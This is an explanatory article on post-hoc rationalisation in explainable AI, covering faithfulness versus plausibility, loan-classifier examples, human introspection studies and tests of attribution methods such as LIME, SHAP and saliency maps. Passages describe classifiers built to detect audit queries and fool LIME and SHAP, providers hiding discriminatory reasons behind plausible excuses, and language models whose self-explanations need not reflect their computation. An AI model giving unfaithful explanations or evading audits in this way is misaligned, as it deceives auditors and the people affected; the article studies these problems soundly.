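# Post-hoc rationalisation of model decisions: why explanations attached after a choice need not recover the choice they explain

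## What it means for an explanation to recover a decision

In machine learning, post-hoc rationalisation means producing an explanation that fits a model's output but whose content does not depend on what caused that output. The subject belongs to explainable AI, the field that tries to make the workings of models intelligible to the people who build them, use them or live with the results. Much of that field studies post-hoc explanations, which the same model or a separate method produces after the output is fixed. Such an explanation may be accurate, but a reader usually cannot tell, because a sensible reason for a decision can look the same as its actual cause.

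Some of the models in question are classifiers, which assign an input to one of several categories, such as spam or not spam for a message, or accept or reject for a loan application. A ranker orders a set of items, as a search engine does with pages, usually by scoring each item and sorting by score. Language models write text one small piece (a token) at a time, computing each piece from the text before it. They can classify and rank, and also answer open questions. All of these models behave according to numerical settings that training adjusts to fit data, so there is often no written rule to consult when someone asks why a model rejected a loan application.

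People get several kinds of explanation in place of the rule. A feature attribution gives each part of the input a score meant to show how much it contributed to the output. For a loan, it might be a bar chart with a long bar beside "debt" and a short one beside "years at address". For a text, it is often a heat map with darker shading on the words that supposedly mattered. A citation attaches a source to a statement in an answer. A chain of thought is the step-by-step text that a language model writes before its final answer, and a reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought.

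### When the explanation arises

A chain of thought comes before the answer. A language model computes each new token from the text so far, so the written steps can influence the answer. But the model may reach the answer without using them.

Some systems fetch documents first and write the answer from them, while others write the answer and then search for a document that agrees with it. Citations usually appear along with the answer, so readers can't tell from the finished page which order the system used.

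Feature attributions come after the output, and so does a language model's reply to the question "why did you say that?", so nothing in the reply can have caused the original answer. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion paper that supplied much of the field's vocabulary, describes an extreme case in which a separate text generator learns to explain a model's decisions from examples of explanations. This training rewards text that resembles a good explanation, but it doesn't guarantee that the text has anything to do with the model's computation.

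An explanation given after a decision can still be accurate. A program that logs each test it applies to an application can print an exact record a week later. For this reason, Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, sort explanations by where their information comes from. They call an explanation "introspective" if it draws on the process that produced the decision, and "post-hoc rationalisation" if it comes from another module or from an observer with only an outsider's view. They allow a continuum between the two. Their use of "rationalisation" is broad, since an outside observer who probes a model patiently may learn a lot about what drives it. In the narrower sense, an explanation is a rationalisation only if its content would have been the same whatever had caused the output.

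### Plausibility, support and faithfulness

Three questions about an explanation are easy to confuse: whether it convinces people, whether it gives good grounds for the output, and whether it describes what produced the output.

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish an explanation's plausibility from its faithfulness. Plausibility is the degree to which the explanation convinces a human reader. Faithfulness is the degree to which it describes what actually produced the model's output, or in their words, how accurately it reflects the model's "true reasoning process". Both terms are still in use, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (October 2026) adopts both definitions.

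Evidence supports a claim when it gives good reason to believe the claim, whether or not anyone used it. A statement of unpaid debts supports the claim that someone may default, even if no lender ever read it. Support can therefore be checked without looking at the model, which makes it the easiest property to check and a tempting substitute for checking whether the evidence influenced the decision. Someone who follows a citation and finds that the source backs the sentence has established support. Citation faithfulness also requires that the source influenced what the model wrote.

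Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot, even in principle, judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to grade the explanation would not need it. Human graders measure plausibility instead. The same objection applies to scoring an explanation against the reasons people think the model ought to have had. Models make mistakes, and a faithful explanation of a mistake should expose a bad reason, which a method that always returned good reasons could not do.

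Nor does it settle the matter if people work better with the explanations than without. Jacovi and Goldberg invent a heat-map system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users come to trust the better-looking heat-maps and their results improve, so the system is of real help to them. Yet every single heat-map is false as an account of what the model relied on. (The example is fictional, but any correlation between how nice an explanation looks and how often the model is right will produce some of the same effect.)

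They worry about cases with more at stake than trivia, such as when a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads the attached explanation, and takes it for the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst kind, because the judge has no reason to discount it as they would an obviously bad one.

### Two loan classifiers

For example, a loan applicant has an income of 40,000, debts of 30,000 and an address in a postcode on a lender's list. Classifier A rejects anyone whose debt exceeds half their income, while classifier B ignores money and rejects anyone from a listed postcode. Both reject this applicant, and both rejections are given the same explanation: "Debt is 75% of income."

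The statement about the applicant's debt is true, and it supports rejection equally well in both cases, since heavy debt is a good reason to doubt that a person can repay. Most people would find it convincing. But it is faithful only to classifier A, because classifier B would have returned the same answer for an applicant with no debt.

Changing the application brings the difference out:

| Application | Debt as share of income | Postcode | Classifier A | Classifier B |
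|---|---|---|---|---|
| As submitted | 75% | listed | rejects | rejects |
| Debt cut to 10,000 | 25% | listed | accepts | rejects |
| Applicant moves | 75% | not listed | rejects | accepts |

An applicant who believes the explanation and pays off 20,000 gets the loan from A but a second refusal from B. The applicant could not have predicted this from the original letter, because the same output can have different reasons behind it. Predicting it would have required looking inside the classifier or trying a changed application.

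"The address is in a listed postcode" faithfully explains B's rejection, but by itself it is poor evidence that this person will default. Many readers would find it less convincing than the sentence about debt, so if they chose the explanation that sounds more reasonable, they would choose the wrong one for B.

Real models seldom base a decision on one factor, so faithfulness becomes a matter of degree. Suppose a third classifier adds 60 points for debt above half of income and 50 points for a listed postcode, and rejects at 100. The applicant scores 110. The sentence about debt now names a real cause, since cutting the debt would reverse the decision, but it omits the postcode, and moving house would reverse the decision too. Neither "faithful" nor "unfaithful" fully describes it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue more generally for a graded notion of faithfulness, because an explanation approximates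 the process and so discards information. Someone who looks hard enough will always find an input for which the explanation doesn't match the process. They think a strictly faithful explanation will probably never be found, but one can hope to show that a method is faithful enough for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs.

Sheh and Monteath point out that one could print every weight and activation of a neural network, and that this would in a sense be a complete account of the decision. However, nobody could use such a printout. A useful explanation is faithful at a level of description that a person can follow, and choosing that level means judging what the person needs to know.

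How faithful an explanation must be depends on its purpose. When a user asks a service robot why it took an odd route, Sheh and Monteath are content with a reason that the user will accept and that fits the robot's behaviour. For accident investigation and legal compliance, they want the true reason.

US lending law falls on the strict side. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on the notices that lenders must send, the reasons for a refusal must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses classifier B and writes "debt too high" fails this standard, however true the sentence and however sound the grounds. The lender must disclose the factor that did the work even if the applicant cannot see its bearing on creditworthiness, although it need not describe how or why the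 factor counted against the applicant. (Whether a lender may lawfully reject people by postcode is a separate question.)

The CFPB amended the regulation twice in 2026, but its *12 CFR Part 1002* lists no change to the duty to state accurate reasons. The April amendments, which took effect on July 21 according to GAO (2026), the congressional audit office, concern matters such as liability for unintended discriminatory effects. The May amendments removed denial reasons from the data that lenders collect on small-business loans, but that data is separate from what lenders tell applicants. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* also includes a 2022 circular on refusals based on complex algorithms. The circular was guidance about the rule, so its withdrawal in May 2025 did not change the rule itself.

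### The human findings behind the word

The experiments that give "rationalisation" a precise sense were done on people and are older than the models. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked how well people can report what influenced their own judgements. In their best-known study, 52 passers-by inspected four identical pairs of nylon stockings and named the pair of best quality. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, yet nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewer asked directly whether position might have mattered, virtually everyone denied it.

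Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their behaviour by consulting general theories about what tends to cause what, rather than by observing their own minds. The strongest evidence for this comes from a study in which 152 students read a harrowing scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, some with and some without a description of a baby's messy crib. Including the description made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, yet 86% of those who had read it said that it had increased the impact. The students who had not read it predicted that it would have done so, and their predictions were extremely close to the others' reports. Both groups gave the same wrong answer, so the reports of those who had read the description give no sign of special access to their own minds.

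These studies do not show how often people misreport their reasons in ordinary life, because Nisbett and Wilson picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They also admit that their own predictions of what would influence people were no better than their subjects' reports. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) raises a philosophical objection, arguing that critics of introspection have confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself. A shopper might know perfectly well that one pair seemed softer, and that this impression settled the choice, without knowing that the pair's position had produced the impression. This argument may well save a form of introspection, but it does less to defend the shopper's explanation as an account of what produced the choice, because the explanation would correctly report the last step but leave out the effect of position.

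The stocking study also leaves open whether any one shopper chose for some other reason, since it shows only that position influenced the group. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, closed this gap with a card trick. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On three of the fifteen pairs, the experimenter covertly handed participants the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 13% of the 354 swaps at once, and no more than 26% when every later sign of detection was counted.

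The participants who did not notice the swap defended a choice they had not made. Raters who did not know which reports followed a swap found them no less specific, emotional or certain than reports on genuine choices. Some participants cited features that only the swapped face had, so their reports cannot describe what produced the original choice. Others gave reasons that fitted only the face they had first picked, such as praising a woman's smile when the woman in the photograph they were holding was not smiling. Their reports therefore sometimes included something from the real decision. Johansson and colleagues drew no conclusion about the mechanism.

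This work supplies a method, though not evidence about machines. We can alter the cause of a choice and see whether the stated reason changes with it. The work also shows that a rationalisation can be true. Nisbett and Wilson held that people who explain themselves from general theories will be right whenever the real cause is obvious. For example, a loan clerk who knows nothing about the classifier might write "debt too high" on every rejection letter where the applicant's debt is more than half of their income. If the lender runs classifier A, all of these letters are correct. If the lender switches to classifier B, the clerk will go on writing the same letters to applicants with large debts, but they will now be wrong.

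## Why an output does not determine the reason for it

Suppose a clerk writes "debt too high" on every rejection letter, knowing the application and the decision but nothing about the classifier. There is a limit to how often anyone with only that information can name the true reason. The same limit applies to a separate program or a language model that works only from the question and the answer.

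Suppose two models return the same output y for the same input x, but for different reasons. An explainer that receives only x and y has the same information in both cases, so it must give the same reason for both or, if it chooses at random, choose with the same probabilities. Any reason it gives is wrong about at least one of the models. Knowing a great deal about the subject of the decision doesn't help, because nothing the explainer has received distinguishes the two models.

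An explainer that sees only the input and output can still guess the reason. Suppose that ten classifiers, each equally likely to be the one in use, all reject an applicant, six because of debt and four because of postcode. An explainer that names debt with probability q and postcode otherwise is right with probability 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q). This is greatest when q = 1, so the best policy is always to name debt, which is right 60% of the time. Naming debt six times in ten lowers the rate to 52%. In general, the best possible success rate is the share of the most common reason among the models that fit, or max P(r | x, y) over the possible reasons r, where x is the input and y is the output.

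A high success rate does not make such an explainer faithful. Even if 99 of 100 classifiers used debt, the explainer would still be rationalising, because it would also name debt for the one that did not use it.

Much of the work on testing explanations has taken for granted that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Jacovi and Goldberg made this premise explicit, calling it the Model Assumption, but did not defend it. Philosophers of science, following Quine, use the term underdetermination for the opposing idea that incompatible explanations can fit all the available evidence equally well. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) applies the term to neural networks, and treats underdetermination as a problem that comes from drawing inferences from finite evidence and that interventions could narrow.

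### The customer's side

The person who receives an explanation also has trouble checking it. In *The Bouncer Problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) compare an online service to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away for their skin colour and gives each of them an excuse they are likely to accept. The service provider rejects a customer using a discriminatory classifier, then builds a second classifier that uses only permitted features and also rejects that customer. It presents the second classifier's reasons as the explanation. Such a classifier always exists, because the provider can at least build one that rejects anyone with exactly that customer's permitted features and accepts everyone else. Le Merrer and Trédan also show how to construct more natural-looking ones.

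The customer can confirm that the explanation matches her details and fits the decision, but she cannot tell from a single reply whether the stated reason would lead to rejection whenever it applied.

Campaigners test bouncers for discrimination by sending people who differ only in the suspected feature. The same method can work on a classifier, because false explanations that hide the use of such a feature must be inconsistent for some inputs. But Le Merrer and Trédan found that a user who compared several explanations from a credit classifier had only a low chance of finding an inconsistency. In their scenario, the provider knows the true reason and hides it, but a sincere explainer with no access to the classifier could give the customer the same explanation.

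### What more access buys

Suppose the explainer can submit one changed application to the classifier in use, and reduces the debt to 10,000. The classifier now accepts if it is one of the six that use debt and still rejects if it is one of the four that use postcode, so the best possible success rate rises from 60% to 100%. If the explainer changed only the applicant's name, all ten would reject again and the rate would stay at 60%. For any query, the best possible success rate is the sum, over all possible replies, of the probability of getting that reply together with its most common reason. This rate is never lower than it was before the query, and how much it rises depends on how the candidates' replies differ.

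Real classifiers combine many features, which makes good queries harder to choose. With thirty yes-or-no features, changing them one at a time takes thirty queries but can miss features that matter only in combination. Trying every combination takes more than a billion queries.

Different procedures can give the same answer to every input, so even a complete record of inputs and outputs may not be enough to find the reason for an output when that reason is a step in the computation. The record is enough when the reason is a factor whose change would alter the output.

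Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found a clean example in small networks that they trained to add numbers modulo 59, which is clock arithmetic with 59 hours. The networks learned to place the numbers around a circle. Some then added the two angles, as one would on a clock face. Others took the midpoint between the two points and worked out which "pizza slice" of the disc it fell in. In both cases the network gives every candidate answer c a score, called a logit, and outputs the candidate with the highest. For inputs a and b, the idealised scores are:

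- **Clock:** cos(w(a + b − c))
- **Pizza:** |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Here w sets the spacing of the numbers around the circle. The extra factor in the Pizza score does not involve c, so it shrinks every candidate's score by the same proportion and leaves the winner unchanged. The final answers therefore don't distinguish the two procedures, but the scores do, because the Pizza score for the correct answer depends on how far apart a and b are. Zhong and colleagues measured this dependence on a scale from 0 to 1, where lower values mean stronger dependence, and found 0.17 for their Pizza network and 0.85 for their Clock network.

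Whether the two networks have different reasons for their answers depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) presents both as versions of one abstract algorithm, despite their low-level differences. Someone who wants an explanation therefore has to choose the level before asking whether the explanation is right.

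Even full access to a network's internals may not narrow the possible explanations to one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to search exhaustively for circuits, meaning parts of the network that reproduce its behaviour on their own. They found 85 perfect circuits, each with an average of 535.8 consistent ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates.

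Some of this abundance probably comes from a loose criterion. The circuit test checks whether a part could do the job alone, and a part may pass even if the whole network doesn't rely on it. But Méloux and colleagues also used a stricter test, in which they altered internal states and checked whether the output changed as a candidate algorithm predicted. Both algorithms they tried fitted perfectly, and together they had 159 different mappings onto the neurons. The number of explanations fell when they trained networks on several tasks at once, at least up to four tasks, so tiny networks with spare capacity may exaggerate the problem. It isn't known how far the result applies to large language models.

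*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) treats this as a problem of statistical identifiability. A question about a network is identifiable if the available observations determine a unique answer. Many common questions are not identifiable, partly because a network can contain several mechanisms that are each sufficient for the same behaviour. To address that redundancy, Méloux and colleagues propose asking richer questions, usually through more targeted interventions. They add that uniqueness may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control the model. A loan applicant has no use for a unique circuit, but does need to know whether the decision was based on their debt or their postcode.

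### Why a late explanation can be faithful

The 60% limit applies to an explainer whose answer depends only on x and y. It does not depend on when the explainer answers, so an explanation can be post hoc and still be faithful. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) accepts that a post-hoc explanation can accurately report what a scientific model relies on. It objects when a scientist then takes the reported feature to belong to the phenomenon that the model describes.

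To show why a model gave an answer, an explanation must depend on the process that produced the answer. A language model explaining its own answer can read the question and the answer, as any outsider can. Unlike an outsider, it also has the parameters that produced the answer, and the usual design stores intermediate results from earlier text and reuses them for each new token. The model may therefore have access to information about the real cause, but its explanation is not guaranteed to use it.

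Training a model to imitate example explanations gives it little incentive to use information about its own computation. The people who write the examples see the question and the correct answer, but never the model's computation, so a perfect imitation of their explanations would depend only on the question and answer. That information is not enough to determine how the model reached its answer. Training on human approval has a similar gap, since human graders judge plausibility. Reusing whatever led to the answer might still be the easiest way for a network to write a good explanation. There is some evidence that models can report on themselves, but ordinary training does not require it.

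In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (2020), Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith raise the same worry about models that output an answer and a rationale together. A large network could learn to do both tasks well without sharing information between them. They quote the developers of one such system, who warned that it "could potentially just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation".

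Wiegreffe and colleagues then looked for signs of a connection in T5, a language model they trained to produce both answers and rationales. When they added noise to the input, the answers and rationales both survived low levels and broke down at about the same point. When they removed the input words that mattered most to the answer and retrained the model, the rationales got worse, and when they removed the words that mattered most to the rationale, the answers got worse. They regard these results as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. The results are fairly weak evidence for it, since a rationaliser that reads the same question would probably pass as well, because noise that garbles the question spoils anything written from it.

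*Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) examined forecasts rather than reports, and found that the considerations models named in advance as decisive had little relation to those that later proved important.

### Predicting first or explaining first

A designer might try to solve the problem by making the model explain before it decides. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, built some models that explain first and others that decide first. The models had to decide whether the first of two sentences entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" contradicts "An adult is walking away, empty-handed." Crowd workers who knew the correct label wrote the training explanations. For this pair, the explanation was that a person holding a stick is not empty-handed.

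In the predict-then-explain system, a classifier chooses the label and another component of the network writes an explanation starting from that label, so the explanation cannot have influenced the label. In the explain-then-predict system, one network writes an explanation from the two sentences and a separate network chooses the label from the explanation alone, so the explanation is a cause of the label.

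Explaining first lowered accuracy slightly, from 83.96% to between 81.59% and 81.71% depending on the version, but the explanations improved. Camburu and colleagues graded the first 100 test cases by hand. Among cases with the right label, they found 34.68% of the explanations correct for predict-then-explain, against 49.8% and 64.27% for the two explain-first versions. The comparison is slightly uneven because they tuned the predict-first system for its labels and the others for their explanations. They concluded that a correct label from an explain-first system is more likely to rest on the right reasons.

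When one network writes an explanation and a second uses it to choose a label, Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that the first must implicitly predict a label before writing. The explanation may then simply carry that label to the second network. Camburu and colleagues' data show how easily this could happen. A network that was given only the human explanations recovered the correct label 96.83% of the time. The wording often reveals the label: "X implies Y" suggests entailment whatever X and Y are. So the second network's choice depends on the explanation, but the reason for that choice may lie in the first network, and the explanation need not describe it.

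In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) call it label leakage when an observer can predict a model's output from the explanation alone. They estimate that human explanations leak about 97% of the time on Camburu and colleagues' task and about 85% of the time on a multiple-choice test of common sense. Leakage undermines a popular test that counts an explanation as good if it helps an observer predict what the model did, because an explanation that merely restates the answer would score very well. Hase and colleagues don't regard leakage as a fault in itself, since a good explanation will often make its conclusion obvious.

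The correction separates leaking from non-leaking explanations, measures how much the explanations in each group change the observer's accuracy compared with seeing the input alone, and averages the two results with equal weight. Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak and raise the observer's accuracy from 80% to 90%, while the other ten lower it from 80% to 70%. The plain average is a gain of 8 points, but the adjusted score is zero.

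On the common-sense test, human explanations had an adjusted score of 14.73. The best system that explained an answer it was given scored 10.32, and the best system that explained from the question alone scored 3.76. Hase and colleagues call these the "rationalizing" and "reasoning" modes, so rationalising worked better by their measure. This makes sense because an explainer that knows the answer is well placed to help someone else predict it. The score measures how informative an explanation is about the output, and an explanation can be very informative in this way without describing the output's cause. Human ratings have the same limitation, since the best predictor of how highly crowd workers rated an explanation was whether it gave away the answer.

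### Ruling out the rationalisers

*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) distinguishes three achievements that studies tend to conflate. Predicting a decision means getting the choice right. Generating a rationale means producing a coherent and believable account of the choice. Explaining the decision means correctly describing what generated or shaped it, which requires evidence beyond what the other two provide. The paper concerns language models that explain human decisions, such as why a person turned down a gamble. The process to be explained is therefore in the person, and even an account perfectly faithful to the model's own computation could be wrong about it.

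Wang lists weaker systems that might produce the same results as a model that can explain choices. One only predicts choices. Others add a narrator to a predictor, write reasons after being told the outcome, repeat textbook theory, or have learned to write whatever judges find plausible. A study that credits a model with explanation should identify which of these systems could have passed its test and show how the evidence excludes them. For instance, if a model attributes a refused gamble to loss aversion, researchers can change what counts as a loss and see whether the choice shifts as that account predicts. There is no particular reason to expect an explanation to pass this test if it was written from only the outcome and the standard vocabulary. The same standard makes sense when a model explains its own output, although the explanation is then about the model's computation.

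*Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026) describes a simulation in which some reasons were written to fit an action already chosen. Groups of language-model agents decided whether to escalate or dismiss security alerts. The model wrote an answer and a one-sentence reason, but the program drew the action at random from the probabilities the model had assigned to the two options, instead of using the written answer. When the action contradicted the reason, the program discarded the reason. If other agents were due to read a reason, the program prompted the model for a new one that fitted the action. Magistrali and Shani call these replacements "post hoc justifications".

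In the runs where agents could read each other's reasons, the random draw that chose the action contradicted the written reason in 27.2% of 92,874 decisions. The program supplied a new reason in 11.0% of all decisions and left the reason blank in 16.2%. The alert affected the probabilities, so a replacement that mentions the evidence may name something that made the action more likely. But the draw chose between the two options, and if it had gone the other way, the other agent would have read a reason for the opposite action. The program kept the remaining reasons, about 73%, only because the draw agreed with them. Those reasons did not produce the actions either, though they may share causes with the actions, since both came from the model's response to the alert.

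## Tests of feature attributions

A feature attribution method knows more than the clerk who sees only the application and the decision, because it can use the model itself. Some methods query the model with altered inputs, while others calculate how its output responds to small changes. This access makes faithful scores possible but doesn't guarantee them. Researchers have mostly tested the methods on models that classify images, text or tables of data. (Ranked lists raise further problems, since an item's position also depends on its rivals.)

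### How the methods compute their scores

The simplest score is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as one input changes slightly. For the model f = 3x₁ + x₂, the gradients are 3 and 1 everywhere. In a neural network they vary from input to input. When the input is an image, the gradients at all the pixels form a picture called a saliency map.

A gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of the input. Classifier A, which rejects anyone whose debt exceeds half their income, rejects an applicant at 75% and would also reject the same applicant at 74%. Its gradient for debt is therefore zero, although debt is the only thing it uses. Integrated Gradients tries to avoid this problem by adding up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of the features, to the actual input. With x̄ as the baseline, the score of feature i is:

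(xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂xᵢ dα

Other variants multiply the gradient by the input, average the gradient over noisy copies of the input (SmoothGrad), or discard negative values while working back through the network (guided backpropagation).

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, needs no access to the model's internals. It removes random subsets of the input's parts, such as words in a text or patches in an image, and records the model's output each time. It then fits a linear model with a limited number of features to these results, giving more weight to altered inputs closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation.

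Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. The explanation highlighted words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. This is a good case for attribution, because people could see from the scores that the classifier relied on bad reasons, which they could not see from its accuracy. Ribeiro and colleagues also acknowledge that if a model is strongly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation, and that if a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no list of image patches can explain why.

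Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Suppose we add the features one at a time, starting with none. Each feature's score is the change in output when it joins, averaged over every possible order:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

F is the set of all features, and the sum runs over every subset S of F that excludes i. The fraction is the share of orderings of F in which exactly the features in S come before i.

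*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a family of methods built on this formula. The paper showed that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of feature scores, only Shapley values have three properties. The scores and a base value add up to the output. An absent feature gets a score of zero. If a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, regardless of which other features are present, its score does not fall. The paper also showed that LIME would produce Shapley values if it weighted its altered inputs in a particular way instead of by its usual rules of thumb.

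Exact Shapley values require the model's output for every subset of features, which is seldom practical when there are many features, so SHAP usually approximates the values. It also needs a definition of f(S), the output for a subset S, when the model cannot run with missing features. A common method is to fill in the missing features with values from other cases, as if the features were independent. This can produce implausible applicants, such as someone with no income and an enormous mortgage.

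### Two rules with the same scores

Dividing credit for an output is different from predicting what would happen if an input changed. Take two inputs that are each 0 or 1, where x₁ = 1 means heavy debt and x₂ = 1 means a listed postcode. An applicant has both, and the baseline has neither. The loan classifier that adds 60 points for debt and 50 for postcode, and rejects at 100, rejects only when both are present. If the lender lowers the threshold to 50, either one is enough. Let an output of 1 mean rejection:

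| | Both needed | Either enough |
|---|---|---|
| Output for this applicant | 1 | 1 |
| Change when debt joins first | 0 | 1 |
| Change when debt joins second | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley score for debt | ½ | ½ |
| Fall in output if only the debt goes | 1 | 0 |

The postcode has the same figures as the debt by symmetry, so both rules give each feature a score of one half. But paying off the debt helps only under the first rule.

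Integrated Gradients gives the same halves if we write the rules as the smooth functions x₁x₂ and x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂. Plain gradients distinguish the rules, because at this applicant they are 1 for each input under the first and 0 for each under the second. Whether LIME distinguishes them depends on a software setting that controls how it weights the four combinations of inputs. If it weights them equally, its coefficients are one half under both rules. As it concentrates the weight near the actual applicant, the coefficients approach 1 under the first rule and 0 under the second.

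These numbers are all calculated correctly. Shapley values distinguish classifiers A and B, because they assign all the credit to debt for one and to postcode for the other. But they lose information when features interact.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2024) proved that this kind of failure is general. Its theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its baseline output. It is linear if, when a model adds together separate functions of single features, each feature's score comes from its own function.

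The theorem assumes that the class of possible models is moderately rich, a condition neural networks easily meet, and that the baseline extends beyond the neighbourhood of the input the user is asking about.

Consider two models with a single feature, which equals 1 at the input and 0 at the baseline. The first model's output rises steadily from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The second's rises from 0 to 2 halfway along, then falls to 1. Completeness requires a score of 1 in both cases, because only one feature can receive the difference in output. Yet a slight increase in the feature raises the first model's output and lowers the second's, so the score doesn't show which way the output would move. Linearity extends the problem to models with many features, since we can add such functions together.

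The theorem concerns yes-or-no questions about how the model behaves near the input. For any rule that answers such a question from the scores, the rate at which it correctly says yes and the rate at which it correctly says no add up to at most 1 in the worst case, which a coin toss also achieves. The result applies to practical tasks such as finding features that the model uses for bad reasons, or telling a rejected applicant what to change. It is a particular problem for SHAP, because the theorem relies on the requirement that scores add up to the output, which also helped to single out Shapley values.

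This is a worst-case result over a large class of models, so SHAP may still do better than chance on a typical trained network. In a linear model, for example, Integrated Gradients gives each feature its weight times its distance from the baseline, from which anyone can work out the effect of a change. The theorem does not cover plain gradients, which are not complete and by definition measure the effect of very small changes. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then testing it directly by evaluating the model repeatedly, which can outperform more complicated attribution methods.

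### Randomising the model

By 2018 researchers had many methods for making saliency maps but little basis for choosing between them beyond how sensible the maps looked. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a minimal test. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers in stages, from the output layer down, and compared each new map with the original. If a map shows what the network has learned, it should change when the learned weights are replaced. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its maps with those of a normally trained network.

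The experiments used Inception v3, an image classifier, and smaller networks trained on pictures of digits and clothing. When layers of a network were randomised, plain gradients changed substantially, as did GradCAM, which locates important regions using the network's last convolutional layer. The maps from guided backpropagation stayed the same however many layers were randomised. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture without using a trained model.

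The Integrated Gradients and gradient × input maps for one photograph still showed the outline of a bird after several stages of randomisation, but the scores changed sign so much that their correlation with the original scores fell to about zero almost immediately. These methods multiply the gradient by the input, so the shape of the input remains visible even when the gradient is noise. Someone looking only at the map could mistake it for a legitimate explanation.

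Defenders of the failing methods replied that the test itself was at fault. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that a map of pure random noise gets close to the best possible score, since it never resembles its predecessor. They also argued that a faithful map should partly survive. If the lower layers ignore the surface of a lake, the lake stays irrelevant whatever the upper layers do with the rest. And when they covered image regions with blurred patches, in order of their scores, the methods came out in nearly the opposite order:

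| Method | After randomising weights | When regions are blurred |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | map changes | weaker |
| Gradient × input, Integrated Gradients | outline stays, signs change | weaker |
| Guided backpropagation | map stays | stronger |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | map changes little | stronger |

(Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output score back through the network and shares it out among the inputs.)

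*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) questioned the choice of task. It used images containing two objects and trained networks to label one or the other. Plain and guided backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label, and both gave visibly different maps for a random network, so this version of the test gives no reason to prefer either method.

These replies weaken the test as a way of ranking methods, but they do not refute the original finding. The argument about lower layers cannot explain why guided backpropagation's maps stayed the same once no trained layer was left. Binder and colleagues accept that a good method should be sensitive to what the model has learned, but they argue that a method can fail the test for other reasons.

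A model's builder can also deliberately make an attribution fail. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built biased classifiers for which both methods reported innocuous features. Both methods query the model with artificial inputs, and a model that can detect these inputs can treat them differently from real applicants. An honest auditor can therefore run a standard tool and still get a misleading answer, whereas in Le Merrer and Trédan's bouncer problem the dishonest provider had to write the false explanation itself.

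### When explanations disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One interviewee had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

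Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. Their simplest measure is the share of top features that two explanations have in common, and a stricter one also requires the same rank. If one explanation lists debt, income and age, and another income, debt and postcode, the first measure is two thirds and the second is zero. For a neural network that predicted a defendant's risk of reoffending from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders (a negative rank correlation) for multiple defendants. On news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words. On photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and SHAP when both scored patches, and 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels.

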